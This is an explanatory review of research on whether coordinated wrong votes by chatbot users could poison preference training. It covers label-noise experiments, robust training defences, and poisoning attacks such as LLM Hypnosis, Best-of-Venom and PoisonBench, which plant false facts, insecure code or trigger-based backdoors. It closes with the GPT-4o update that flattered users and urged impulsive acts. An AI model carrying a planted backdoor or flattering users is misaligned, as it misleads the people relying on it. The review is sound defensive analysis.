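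In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) proved that one dishonest labeller can, in theory, ruin the result for everyone under an RLHF method that combines several labellers' preferences. In their example, the labeller claims to care intensely about a feature that doesn't matter to anybody, so no one else's labels counteract the claim. This is less worrying for chatbots because the proof assumes that every labeller supplies the same number of labels. One labeller out of ten then provides a tenth of the data, whereas one chatbot user provides almost none. They also show that any method that gives nobody a reason to lie must, in the worst case, serve the group much worse than the best possible policy. Their compromise estimates each person's preferences separately and takes a median, but this needs many labels per person, and most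 chatbot users have probably rated only a handful of answers.

### Planting a pattern and erasing one

The theory of *algorithmic collective action* is about how large a group must be to control what a company's model learns. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) imagine a company that trains a classifier, a model that assigns each input a label. A fraction $\alpha$ of the people who supply the data follow an agreed strategy, and the rest behave normally. The smallest fraction that achieves a chosen rate of success is the group's *critical mass*.

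The group can try to *plant a signal*, which means teaching the classifier to give a chosen label whenever some pattern appears. Targeted voting is a version of this. Two quantities set the difficulty. One is $\xi$, the share of ordinary data that already contains the pattern. The other is $\Delta$, the most by which the usual label beats the group's label on such data. If the company fits its data perfectly, a success rate of $S$ is certain once the group reaches

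$$\alpha = \frac{\Delta\,\xi}{(1-S) + \Delta\,\xi}$$

In the hardest case, $\Delta = 1$, a group that supplies 1% of the data can reach a 90% success rate if the pattern appears in one ordinary example in 1,000. If the pattern appears in one in 100,000, 0.01% of the data is enough. If it appears in a tenth of all data, the formula requires 50%. In a test on résumés, Hardt and colleagues planted a signal by altering fewer than 0.5% of the training examples.

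The group in the planting theorem could rewrite both the text and its label. Chatbot users write the question and choose the rating, but the model writes the answer, so they can't vote for a falsehood that the model never produces. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of models that influence the world they make predictions about, adds that the theorem covers predictions, not what the group gains from them. A group might plant a wrong date without changing anything the company does.

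A group can also try to *erase a signal*, so that the classifier ignores some information. Undirected wrong voting is closer to this, since it aims to stop ratings from reflecting quality. The difficulty depends on $\tau$, which measures how much the information changes the expected label. With a perfect fit, the sufficient size is

$$\alpha = \frac{\tau}{\tfrac{1}{2}(1-S) + \tau}$$

Suppose half of a chatbot's answers are good and get a thumbs-up 90% of the time, and the other half are bad and get one 40% of the time. The average is 65%, so knowing an answer's quality changes the expectation by 25 points and $\tau$ is 0.25. Because ratings depend mostly on quality, the formula guarantees a group 90% success in erasing its effect only if the group supplies 83% of the ratings.

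A smaller group might succeed, because the formula gives a sufficient size, not a necessary one. In Hardt and colleagues' erasure strategy, members give every answer the rating that is most likely when quality is unknown, here a thumbs-up, instead of reversing their votes. If 20% of the ratings came from such a group, bad answers would get a thumbs-up 52% of the time, and a classifier that picks the likelier label would predict "up" for good and bad answers alike. But a reward model produces scores, and its training data would still show 92% approval for good answers and 52% for bad ones. Applying the theory of classifiers to a model that ranks answers therefore overstates the group's effect.

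Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025) later derived limits for finite amounts of data in *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms*, and found that success rises in steps. Each variant of a pattern resists change to a different degree, depending on how often the group's data contains it and how strongly other people's data points the other way. A group's absolute size also matters, because members who pool their data can estimate how everyone else behaves. With 100 members, an estimated percentage might be off by about 12 points, and with 10,000 by about 1. Better estimates would help a group trying to erase a signal more than one that has already picked its false answer.

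Campaigns can also interfere with each other. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) derives limits that depend on the groups' sizes and on how closely their aims agree. Two groups that promote different false answers to the same question would split their votes. But wrong votes with no shared target could make a targeted campaign easier, because they weaken the honest signal it has to beat. When Hardt and colleagues randomised some of the labels in their résumé data, a group that could change only the text was much more successful.

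### Where the models fail

The vote counts from Hoeffding's inequality assume independent votes. One person's ratings aren't independent, and protesters who read the same forum may all react to the same kinds of answer. In the extreme case where each rater casts ten identical votes, the company needs 240 votes to learn as much as it would from 24 independent ones. The formula also assumes that protesters have the same honest preferences as everyone else. If they dislike chatty answers more than most people do, their wrong votes will push the model toward chattier answers, even though nobody planned it.

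Users also rate answers on some subjects more often than others. Han and colleagues found that hearts cluster in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing. If honest users rate 2% of answers about personal writing but only 0.2% of answers about tax, and one user in 1,000 votes wrongly on every answer, the wrong votes make up about 5% of the ratings on writing and 33% of those on tax. Wrong votes could average 9% across the whole service and still be the majority in a few subjects, where even an undirected protest would reverse what the model learns.

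The formulas all describe a single round of training, but companies retrain repeatedly. If each round starts from the previous model, retraining strengthens whichever answer has the majority of votes. In the earlier example, honest votes multiply the odds of answer A by 3 each round, and votes with a 10% wrong share multiply them by 2.3. After two rounds the odds are 9 to 1 with honest votes and 5.4 to 1 with the wrong ones mixed in. A third round with the wrong votes raises the odds to 12.7 to 1, so the protest has caused a delay. But if 60% of the votes on an obscure question favour a false answer, each round multiplies the odds of that answer by 1.5, and five rounds multiply them by 7.6.

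Users' reactions could change this pattern in either direction. As a false answer appears more often, more people who know it is wrong will see it and give it a thumbs-down. But the model will also produce the true answer less often, so users will have fewer chances to give that one a thumbs-up.

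## Experiments with undirected wrong labels

Researchers have often run experiments that resemble an undirected protest. They take a set of preference pairs, reverse a random share of the labels, train a model on the result and measure how much worse it gets. Reversing 10% of the labels corresponds to a wrong-vote share of 10%, if protesters choose what to rate at random. The models usually lose a little quality at 10% and much more at 30% or 40%. Even so, training on the labels generally still improves the model until the share approaches 50%.

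### How often honest raters disagree

Wrong votes would join data that already contains many mistakes and disagreements. The figure usually cited is from OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, whose raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) quotes it alongside 76% for an earlier project on summaries. If every comparison had a right answer and raters missed it independently at the same rate, 73% agreement would mean that each rater was wrong about 16% of the time.

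Newer figures are no better. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to judge pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a set of about 160,000 comparisons that Anthropic released in 2022. Their choices matched the recorded labels only 56% of the time. Wu also secretly swapped some of their choices, then showed them the answer they had rejected and asked why they had picked it. In 91% of the 200 swaps, the participants didn't notice or didn't object. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found a rater who had scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions.

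Some of the recorded labels are probably mistakes. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) studied a reward model whose training data included HH-RLHF, and found that it still scored the rejected answer higher in 26% of the pairs. They compared it with an earlier version that hadn't trained on HH-RLHF. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label 34% of the time where both versions contradicted it, and 86% of the time where both matched it.

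In most of the experiments below, "0% reversed" therefore means that the researchers added no wrong labels, not that the data had none.

### What random reversal does to a model's answers

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, avoided this problem by training a large reward model on human preferences and treating its labels as correct. A smaller model, T5-Large, which has 770 million *parameters* (the adjustable numbers that training sets), then wrote summaries of Reddit posts and replies in conversations. The researchers paired up its answers, labelled the pairs with the reward model, reversed between 5% and 50% of the labels, and trained T5-Large on them with DPO. They measured the *win rate*, which is how often the trained model's answer beat the starting model's.

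When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, each additional 10 points of wrong labels lowered the win rate by less than 10 points, but above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 or 30. The trained model still won more than half of its comparisons at 45%. Training made the model worse only at 50%, where the labels contain no information.

This is roughly what the theory predicts. The number of votes needed to identify the better answer grows by a factor of 1.6 at 10% wrong votes, 6 at 30% and 100 at 45%, so a dataset of fixed size can quickly become too small as the share of wrong votes rises.

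T5-Large is small and old, but newer models show a similar decline. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-3-1.7B, with about 3 billion and 1.7 billion parameters. The researchers reversed 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels in two human datasets, one of conversations and one of summaries. They tested DPO and reward models separately. For the reward models, the starting model wrote 20 answers to each prompt and the reward model chose one. GPT-5 compared the answers from each method with the starting model's answers, and the table gives the win rates in percent.

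| Model and task | DPO, 0% reversed | DPO, 20% | DPO, 40% | Reward model, 0% reversed | Reward model, 20% | Reward model, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, conversations | 85.4 | 80.4 | 69.8 | 80.0 | 78.3 | 69.7 |
| Llama, summaries | 72.2 | 64.6 | 56.1 | 79.4 | 76.4 | 69.1 |
| Qwen, conversations | 75.4 | 68.2 | 58.2 | 63.4 | 55.5 | 43.9 |
| Qwen, summaries | 73.9 | 65.4 | 54.5 | 81.3 | 76.2 | 63.3 |

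With DPO, reversing the first 20% of labels lowered performance by 5 to 9 points, and reversing the next 20% lowered it by another 8 to 11. The decline is more gradual than in Gao and colleagues' experiment, although these results wouldn't show a sudden drop between 40% and 50%. In one case, the reward model's choices lost to ordinary answers more often than they won. That isn't surprising if the data was already noisy. If a quarter of the original labels were wrong, reversing 40% of all labels at random would leave 45% wrong.

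In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 20,000 preference pairs. Their test is closer to the protesters' question because it compares versions trained with some labels reversed to a version trained on the original labels, instead of to the starting model. A win rate of 50% therefore means no damage. With ordinary direct preference optimization (DPO), the win rate was 45.9% with 10% of the labels reversed, 41.7% with 20% and 34.5% with 30%.

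If one user in 1,000 protested, wrong votes might make up about 9% of the total. At that share, Luo and colleagues' result suggests that the undamaged model would win about 54 of every 100 comparisons with the damaged one. The loss is real, but few individual users would notice it. The followers of r/poison might reach a share of 0.9%. If the harm shrinks in proportion, the loss would then be about 0.4 points, less than the variation of about 1 point between repeated runs of the undamaged model.

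Both estimates are probably too high for a commercial chatbot, because the reversed labels were in the only preference data these models trained on, whereas companies combine ratings with other signals. But the models were also very likely far smaller than the leading chatbots. The largest ones trained on deliberately reversed labels were reward models with 7 billion parameters, and it is unclear whether larger models are less affected by such labels.

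### Damage that accuracy tests can miss

A reward model can lose much of its confidence while still ranking most answers correctly. Shen and colleagues trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four public datasets. With 30% of the labels reversed, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, but their predictions moved towards 50-50.

Wu measured both effects on HH-RLHF, using reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between the scores of the better and worse answers shrank much faster, halving when 16% of labels were reversed for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. As more labels were reversed, the smaller model's scores also depended more on answer length.

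The smaller gaps led to worse choices. Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, used the damaged reward models to choose among them, and scored the chosen answers with an undamaged reward model. The benefit of choosing shrank as the share of reversed labels rose, and at 50% the choices were no better than random. Yet the damaged models' scores for their own choices kept rising as the number of available answers grew, so a company that looked only at those scores would not notice the damage.

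Wu's statistical tests could detect even 10% reversed labels, but they required either several training runs or a reward model known to be clean. Wu argues that ordinary training pipelines have neither. This seems too pessimistic for the largest companies, which could train a comparison model on the labels they buy from paid raters. Still, bad labels sometimes go unnoticed. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used public dataset, that nobody found until months after the release. Correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

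### Training methods that tolerate wrong labels

Companies can make training less sensitive to wrong labels without identifying the wrong ones. Robust DPO, the corrected method from Chowdhury and colleagues, changes the *loss*, which is the penalty that training tries to reduce. Let $L_{\text{given}}$ be the ordinary DPO loss for a label as recorded, and $L_{\text{reversed}}$ the loss if the label pointed the other way. If the wrong-vote share is $s$, the corrected loss is

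$$L_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-s)\,L_{\text{given}} - s\,L_{\text{reversed}}}{1-2s}$$

When $s$ is 10%, this equals 1.125 times the loss for the recorded label minus 0.125 times the loss for the opposite label. Suppose that answer A is better than answer B, and that nine out of ten labels favour A. The nine correct labels contribute $10.125\,L_A - 1.125\,L_B$, and the wrong one contributes $1.125\,L_B - 0.125\,L_A$. The total is $10\,L_A$, the same as for ten correct labels. The correction gives this result only on average, because the share of wrong labels can differ from 10% by chance, especially in a small dataset.

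Chowdhury and colleagues tested robust DPO by training GPT-2 Large, an older language model, to continue film reviews in a positive tone. With 40% of the labels reversed, ordinary DPO averaged a score of 0.88, while robust DPO reached 0.99, the same as ordinary DPO on clean data. The task was easy because they kept only pairs with a clear difference in tone. In Luo and colleagues' harder test, robust DPO recovered about 85% of the lost win rate with 10% of labels reversed but only about a third with 30% reversed, even though they gave it the true share of reversed labels.

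Wang and colleagues developed a loss that needs only an upper limit on that share. Their method gives little weight to labels that the model strongly contradicts, whereas ordinary DPO gives them the most weight. With 40% of the conversation labels reversed, Llama trained with this method had a win rate of 85.6%, about the same as with ordinary DPO and no labels reversed. On two models with 8 billion parameters, the method beat ordinary DPO by 4 and 9 points even with no labels reversed. Companies therefore have a reason to use methods like this whether or not anyone is protesting.

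Luo and colleagues' own method gives each label a weight. It first trains a model with ordinary DPO, then measures how strongly each label conflicts with that model. Labels that match the model keep their full weight, and those that conflict strongly lose some of it. The method then retrains the model with the new weights and repeats the process. The resulting models won 53% to 55% of comparisons with a model trained with ordinary DPO on the original labels, and they did no worse as the share of reversed labels rose from 10% to 30%. The method also won 53% when no labels were reversed, so part of the gain probably came from handling errors already in the data.

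*PLC-DPO* (2026) describes a method that allows for each label being correct, reversed or a tie. The method did equally well in Luo and colleagues' tests, although it corrected reversed labels no more than others. A company can apparently undo most of the harm from random wrong votes without identifying who cast them.

### Filters and the honest minority

The more obvious defence is to remove suspicious labels. Gao and colleagues tried keeping only the pairs in which one answer was clearly better. This helped when the mistakes were mostly on close calls, as honest mistakes tend to be. It did not help against random reversals, which are just as common in clear cases as in close ones. The setting that consistently worked also discarded more than half of the data.

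To catch wrong votes, a filter has to look for votes that contradict a trained model, and many of those are honest. If 75% of people prefer answer A and 10% of votes are wrong votes, answer B gets 30 of every 100 votes. About 22 or 23 of those are honest, and only 7 or 8 are wrong. A filter that deleted every vote for B would remove three honest votes for each wrong one.

Luo and colleagues had the same problem with real data. Their method reduced the weight of about 30% of the reversed labels, but also of 11% to 13% of the others. When 10% of the labels were reversed, roughly three-quarters of those it gave less weight had not been reversed. Some of these may have been honest mistakes, but others were presumably minority preferences. Wang and colleagues' theory assumes that everyone truly prefers the same answer in each pair, so it counts all disagreement as error.

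Companies would do better to judge accounts than single votes. If honest users agree with the reward model 75% of the time and wrong voters 25% of the time, then after 20 ratings an honest user will have agreed about 15 times and a wrong voter about 5. A rule that flagged everyone with 10 or fewer agreements would catch nearly all of the wrong voters and about 1 in 70 honest users. But if only 1% of these accounts belonged to protesters, the rule would still flag more honest users than protesters. The company could reduce the weight of flagged accounts instead of deleting their ratings. It could also reverse the votes of an account that was reliably wrong, since the answer that account voted against would reliably be the better one.

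This only works if the company can link ratings to accounts and users rate often enough. The experiments with reversed labels don't test it, because they don't assign labels to particular people. Giving every account equal total weight is simpler, because it doesn't require judging who is honest.

Removing unreliable raters can also change which values a model learns. Ghafouri and colleagues examined PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. They measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, compared with random selections of that person's ratings. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the less consistent half. Removing the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

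The headline percentage may combine two separate results. Ghafouri and colleagues' appendix describes a simulation with five raters per prompt, in which 17 verdicts changed when only consistent raters voted and 11 changed when only inconsistent raters did. The measure of consistency is also debatable, because a rater who carefully separates mild from serious prompts within a theme will give more varied ratings and so look less consistent. The researchers didn't train a model on the filtered data, so the effect on a chatbot is unknown. If the pattern carries over, a company that responded to a protest by removing erratic raters could end up with a more cautious chatbot, even if the wrong votes themselves had hardly any effect.

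### From random reversal to real voters

People don't choose what to rate at random, so a protest could be weaker or stronger than the experiments suggest. To vote wrongly on purpose, a protester has to know which answer is good. That is easiest when the difference is obvious, but wrong votes on obvious cases do less damage and are easier to catch. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs that were easiest to tell apart, the smaller reward model ranked 23% of test pairs differently. Reversing the hardest 30% instead changed its ranking of 40% of test pairs, almost as many as reversing half of all labels at random. In simulations where only clear-cut labels were wrong, Luo and colleagues' method flagged 95% of the wrong labels and less than 1% of the correct ones.

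Wrong votes can do much more harm when they follow a pattern. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reports how often a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO ranked pairs of answers correctly. Reversing 10% of the labels at random lowered its accuracy from 63.3% to 62.3%. Reversing 10% based on the length of the answers lowered it to 51.7%, barely better than guessing. Protesters could produce such a pattern by accident, for example if most of them gave a thumbs-down to long, thorough answers because those looked good.

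Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found that random errors and errors concentrated on close calls did about the same harm. This is probably because their close calls had at most a 50% chance of being mislabelled, whereas Wu reversed every label in the hardest group. The most important factor is probably whether wrong labels outnumber correct ones for some recognisable kind of answer. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, propose a training method for this situation, which estimates the chance of a reversed label from each pair's features instead of assuming the same rate for all pairs.

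These experiments also reversed comparisons between two answers, while most chatbot ratings are a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer. A computer chose which labels to reverse in all of them, so we can still only guess which answers protesters would rate wrongly.

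## Experiments with coordinated votes for a chosen answer

Targeted voting may need far fewer votes than undirected wrong voting, because every vote favours the same answer. Several research teams have tested this by adding *poisoned* examples to training data. These are written or labelled to teach a chosen behaviour. A few hundred can be enough to make a small model accept a false claim or write insecure code, but the models in these experiments lost almost no general ability.

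### An attacker with only prompts and ratings

Most research on poisoned preferences assumes an attacker who can both write and label the answers. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) instead assumed an attacker who, like an ordinary user, can only type prompts and rate the answers.

The attacker used prompts that made the model sometimes produce a true statement and sometimes a false one, then rated the false statements as good and the true ones as bad. With these prompts, GPT-5 produced the false statement 43% of the time, and the study's two small models did so 47% and 68% of the time.

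The researchers built a training set of 2,000 rated answers without involving real users. Of these, 200 came from the attacker and the rest came from UltraFeedback, which stood in for everyone else's ratings. They trained Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, using KTO, the method suited to thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings of single answers. They also checked the results on a second model of the same size.

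The researchers tried to plant three kinds of content: a claim that an invented animal, the "wag", really exists; false financial news, such as a sudden fall in the stock market; and a habit of writing code that skips a security check when it connects to a website. They then questioned the model without the attacker's prompts, using open-ended questions and multiple-choice questions with one true and one false option.

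| What the attacker tried to plant | False or insecure option chosen in multiple choice | Effect on open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | 51% or 65%, depending on the version of the attack | No clear effect |
| False financial news | 81% | No clear effect |
| Insecure code | 53% | Insecure in 60% of answers |

Before the training, the model chose the false claim about the animal only 5% of the time, so the votes had a large effect. But with two options, random guessing would be wrong half the time, so a score of 51% means the model had lost its preference for the truth. Only the 65% version shows that it had come to prefer the falsehood. The result for financial news is further above chance, but the model already chose the false headlines 34% of the time before the attack.

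### Why the false facts mostly stayed out of open answers

The last column of the table matters more to a protest because people usually ask chatbots open-ended questions. When Hillel and colleagues trained the model on 1,000 to 5,000 examples, with 10% to 40% of them poisoned, it still gave its usual answers about the invented animal and the financial news. In a preliminary test, false content appeared in 16% of open-ended answers when the attacker supplied 5,000 of 10,000 examples. To supply half the ratings a company uses in training, protesters would have to submit as many of them as all other users combined.

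Insecure code was the exception. The researchers suggest that strengthening something a model has already learned is easier than teaching it a new fact that contradicts what it has learned. This is plausible, since public code contains many programs that skip the security check, whereas no text describes a wag. If they are right, voters are more likely to succeed at reinforcing a model's existing bad behavior than at teaching it made-up facts.

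The two kinds of test aren't perfectly comparable, because the researchers used a much lower learning rate for the open-ended tests to keep the model from breaking down. But another experiment suggests that the learning rate isn't the main reason for the gap. When the attacker could put ordinary questions with false answers directly into the training data, the model chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice questions and gave it in 93% of open-ended answers. So training on ratings can firmly plant a false fact. Ordinary users probably struggle to do this because they need unusual prompts to get the false answer at all, and what the model learns from those prompts only partly carries over to normal questions.

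Hillel and colleagues describe the attack as something a single user could do. One person could rate 200 answers, but in the experiment those ratings made up a tenth of all the training data, and the company did not limit how much one account could contribute. The researchers acknowledge that commercial chatbots may have safeguards they couldn't test, and they contacted the major providers about the problem.

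### Attackers who can write the answers

Attackers with more access do much better. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) assumed that an attacker could add complete preference pairs, including the answers, to a public dataset. The aim was to make a model mention a chosen company or group, such as Coca Cola or refugees, positively or negatively. They poisoned two datasets, one drawn from Reddit upvotes and downvotes, by adding pairs equal to 1% to 5% of the original data.

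In 80% to 95% of comparisons on average, a reward model trained on the result scored the attacker's answer above the one people had originally liked best. It ranked ordinary pairs of answers as accurately as a clean reward model, so a routine accuracy check wouldn't have revealed the problem.

The researchers then used this reward model to train a language model with 11 billion parameters. In each round, the language model wrote 32 answers to each prompt, and the researchers trained it on the one the reward model scored highest. They counted an attack as successful if at least 10% of the top-scoring answers mentioned the target in the intended way. After three rounds, the attack had succeeded in 18 of 24 cases. Positive mentions were easier to produce than negative ones. In 10 of the 12 attempts at positive mentions, they appeared in at least 95% of the top-scoring answers, while five of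 the attempts at negative mentions produced them in 3% or less.

This success came partly from access that voters don't have, because the attacker's answers were also among the examples the language model imitated before the reward model was involved. Baumgärtner and colleagues estimate that an attacker who could affect only the reward model would probably succeed only if the language model already mentioned the target in more than about 5% of its answers. Chatbot users are in roughly this position, so they might get a chatbot to praise a company it often mentions anyway, but would find it much harder to make it bring up an obscure one. As a simple defence, the researchers suggest taking the examples for imitation and the data for the reward model from different sources.

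An attack's success also depends heavily on the model. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) ran the same attacks on 22 open models. They used a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular word or phrase, the *trigger*. In one set of tests, they poisoned 3% of the preference pairs so that the trigger would make the model mention a company or a political subject. The frequency of such mentions rose by less than 1 percentage point in the most resistant model and by 82 points in the most susceptible one.

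Larger models weren't reliably more resistant. The most resistant model had 9 billion parameters and the most susceptible had 14 billion. Susceptibility varied so widely that the results for the two 7-billion-parameter models in *LLM Hypnosis* are weak evidence of how a particular commercial chatbot would respond to the same votes.

### DPO and older RLHF under attack

A company's training method also matters. Researchers have compared DPO with the older form of RLHF, which usually uses an algorithm called *proximal policy optimization* (PPO) to train the language model against the reward model.

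Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, tried to make a model give harmful answers in response to a trigger. In their attacks on DPO, poisoning 0.5% of the data, about 212 preference pairs, was enough, whereas earlier attacks on PPO had needed at least 4%.

DPO looks eight times as vulnerable only because the 0.5% figure depends on knowledge that no chatbot user has. The researchers first trained a copy of the model on clean data and used it to find the pairs that would have the most influence. When they chose pairs at random, DPO also needed 4% to 5%. The most influential pairs also differed from model to model, and those for Llama 2 had almost nothing in common with those for the other two models tested.

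*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that DPO was easier to poison than a reward model with PPO, even when the poisoned pairs were chosen at random. This attack also used a trigger to make models comply with harmful requests. Under DPO, poisoning 2% of the preference pairs made the attack succeed every time. Under a reward model and PPO, poisoning 5% had almost no effect by itself. It worked on the larger models only if someone had also poisoned the supervised examples that the model imitated earlier, which chatbot users don't write.

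Sanderson and colleagues also found that preference training on clean data almost completely suppressed a backdoor learned from the supervised examples. A company might suppress a planted answer in the same way by training on users' ratings first and paid workers' labels afterwards, but the experiments didn't test that order.

These results seem to conflict with those Hillel and colleagues got when they repeated their experiment with DPO. Even with 10% of the pairs poisoned, the false claim reached only 11% in multiple-choice tests and 5% in open-ended answers. They call this "comparable to KTO", which is hard to accept because KTO produced 51% to 65% in the same multiple-choice tests. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) also reports modest results for DPO. With 10% of pairs poisoned, the attack succeeded 30% of the time on one model and 7% on another.

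A possible explanation from that work is that DPO raises the probability of one answer relative to another, which doesn't necessarily make that answer common. Suppose a model gives the true answer 90% of the time and the false one 1% of the time. If training lowers these to 9% and 0.5%, the false answer becomes more likely relative to the true one, but users will see it half as often as before.

The difference between the tests probably matters more. Sanderson and colleagues tested their models with the trigger phrase they had used in training. Hillel and colleagues removed the attacker's prompts and asked ordinary questions, which is a fairer test of what other users would see. DPO can evidently train a model to react to a fixed phrase, but there is much less evidence that votes used in DPO can change the model's answers to everybody else.

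### Does the number or the share of poisoned examples matter?

Researchers have found evidence that the effect of an attack depends on the share of training examples that are poisoned, and also evidence that it depends on the number. A protest has to grow along with the company's training data if the share matters, but a few hundred votes might be enough if the number does, however many other people use the chatbot.

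The best-known evidence on how many poisoned documents an attack needs is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added documents designed to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text for the largest models, which were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

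The pattern also held in fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

The 250 documents were text written by an attacker, not ratings, and the models behaved normally unless the trigger appeared. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a tiny group can ruin a chatbot, though people sometimes cite it as proof. Further training on clean text also weakened a similar backdoor, and the researchers didn't test whether any of their pretraining backdoors would survive a commercial chatbot's full post-training.

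*LLM Hypnosis* provides some evidence that the number of poisoned examples also matters when the poisoning is done through votes. With only 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose the false financial news 73% of the time, compared with 34% without them.

Adding clean data can even help an attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) took 5,000 lists of numbers from a model instructed to answer everything in German, and attached the user name Michael to all of them. A second model trained only on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists with other names or no name to the training data, the model answered in German 72% of the time if the user was called Michael, and never otherwise.

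According to the researchers, the model needed the ordinary lists for comparison to learn whether the name had anything to do with German. The effect still required a minimum number of poisoned examples, and it disappeared when the researchers removed the name.

Fu and colleagues found that the effect of their attacks followed a regular curve as the share of poisoned examples rose. This is evidence that the effect depends on the share rather than the number of poisoned examples, but it can't settle the question, because in a dataset of fixed size the two rise together.

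Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, provide stronger evidence, because they studied general damage instead of a backdoor. They corrupted part of the text used to train language models and measured how much worse the models became at predicting ordinary text. The increase in error, $\Delta$, approximately followed

$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

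where $\varepsilon$ is the corrupted share of the text, and $C$ and $a$ depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. In the simplest theory $a$ is 2, so reducing the corrupted share from 10% to 1% would reduce the damage by a factor of 100. In the researchers' own experiments $a$ wasn't a whole number, and explaining why is the main purpose of their theory. They note that they had to corrupt a larger share of the text than researchers who plant backdoors do, because they wanted to make the whole model worse.

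The two sets of findings are compatible if the effect of poisoned examples depends on how much of the other data contradicts them. Ordinary text almost never contains a secret trigger phrase, so adding more of it doesn't teach the model that the phrase is harmless. Ordinary ratings are also unlikely to mention wags. Hillel and colleagues similarly suggest that most clean feedback can't cancel the planted claim because it has nothing to do with it. But every honest rating of a good answer contradicts a campaign against good answers in general, so the campaign's share of the ratings matters when the aim is general damage.

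Most real targets would fall between these extremes. Many honest users ask about the stock market, and some would give a thumbs-down to a false report of a crash. Hillel and colleagues' clean data probably contained few ratings of the experiment's false headlines, so their results may understate how many votes a false claim about a popular subject would need.

Theoretical work on preference poisoning also suggests that the number of examples an attacker needs depends on what the attacker can change. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* derives limits on how many examples an attacker must add to force a chosen behaviour. According to *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), which summarises this research, an attacker who adds examples may need many, while one who can choose which existing labels to reverse needs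 only a few. Chatbot users can add their own ratings but can't change anyone else's.

### From one false answer to a worse model

Planting a false answer in a model hardly affects the rest of its behaviour. When Hillel and colleagues gave the attacker direct access to the training data, the model's score on a short general knowledge test went from 63.2% to 62.9%. The score also stayed about the same when the attacker could only submit prompts and ratings. In most of the models that Fu and colleagues attacked, behaviour without the trigger changed by less than 2%.

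These attackers wanted to go unnoticed, so they had no reason to lower a model's general ability. The results therefore don't rule out that coordinated votes could lower it, and a short test could also miss a small loss. But the results do show that success at planting one answer is not evidence of general damage.

Pathmanathan and colleagues came closer to testing what the protesters want. Besides planting backdoors, they tried to make models more harmful on all prompts, with no trigger, which took far more poisoned data. They had to reverse about 25% of the labels when they picked the most influential ones, and about 50% to get the same effect when they picked at random. They call even 25% impractical. Making a model less competent, rather than more harmful, might take a different share.

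Protesters might instead hope to damage a model by planting many separate falsehoods. A single model in Clarke and colleagues' experiments learned five backdoors, each linking a different name to a different language, so training can plant more than one at a time. If only the number of votes mattered, planting 1,000 false claims with 200 votes each would take 200,000 votes, or four or five from each of r/poison's 46,000 followers.

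In *LLM Hypnosis*, 200 votes per claim changed multiple-choice results but had no clear effect on what the model said about the invented animal in open-ended answers. With 5,000 votes per claim, 16% of open-ended answers contained false content. At that level, the same campaign would need 5 million votes, or about 109 from each follower. The followers would also have to agree on every falsehood and vote on the right questions. Even if this worked, the model would be unreliable on 1,000 questions and about as good as before on everything else.

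## What has happened in live products and public voting sites

The experiments on wrong labels mostly used small models and votes generated by researchers. Ratings in live products come from real users, but outsiders can't see how many are insincere, and none of the known cases was a protest. The most important case is the GPT-4o update of April 2025, in which thumbs ratings probably helped make ChatGPT worse.

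### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released the update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, over two days, starting on Thursday, 24 April 2025. The new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI, also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, after two days of monitoring, the company had concluded that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday, 28 April, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

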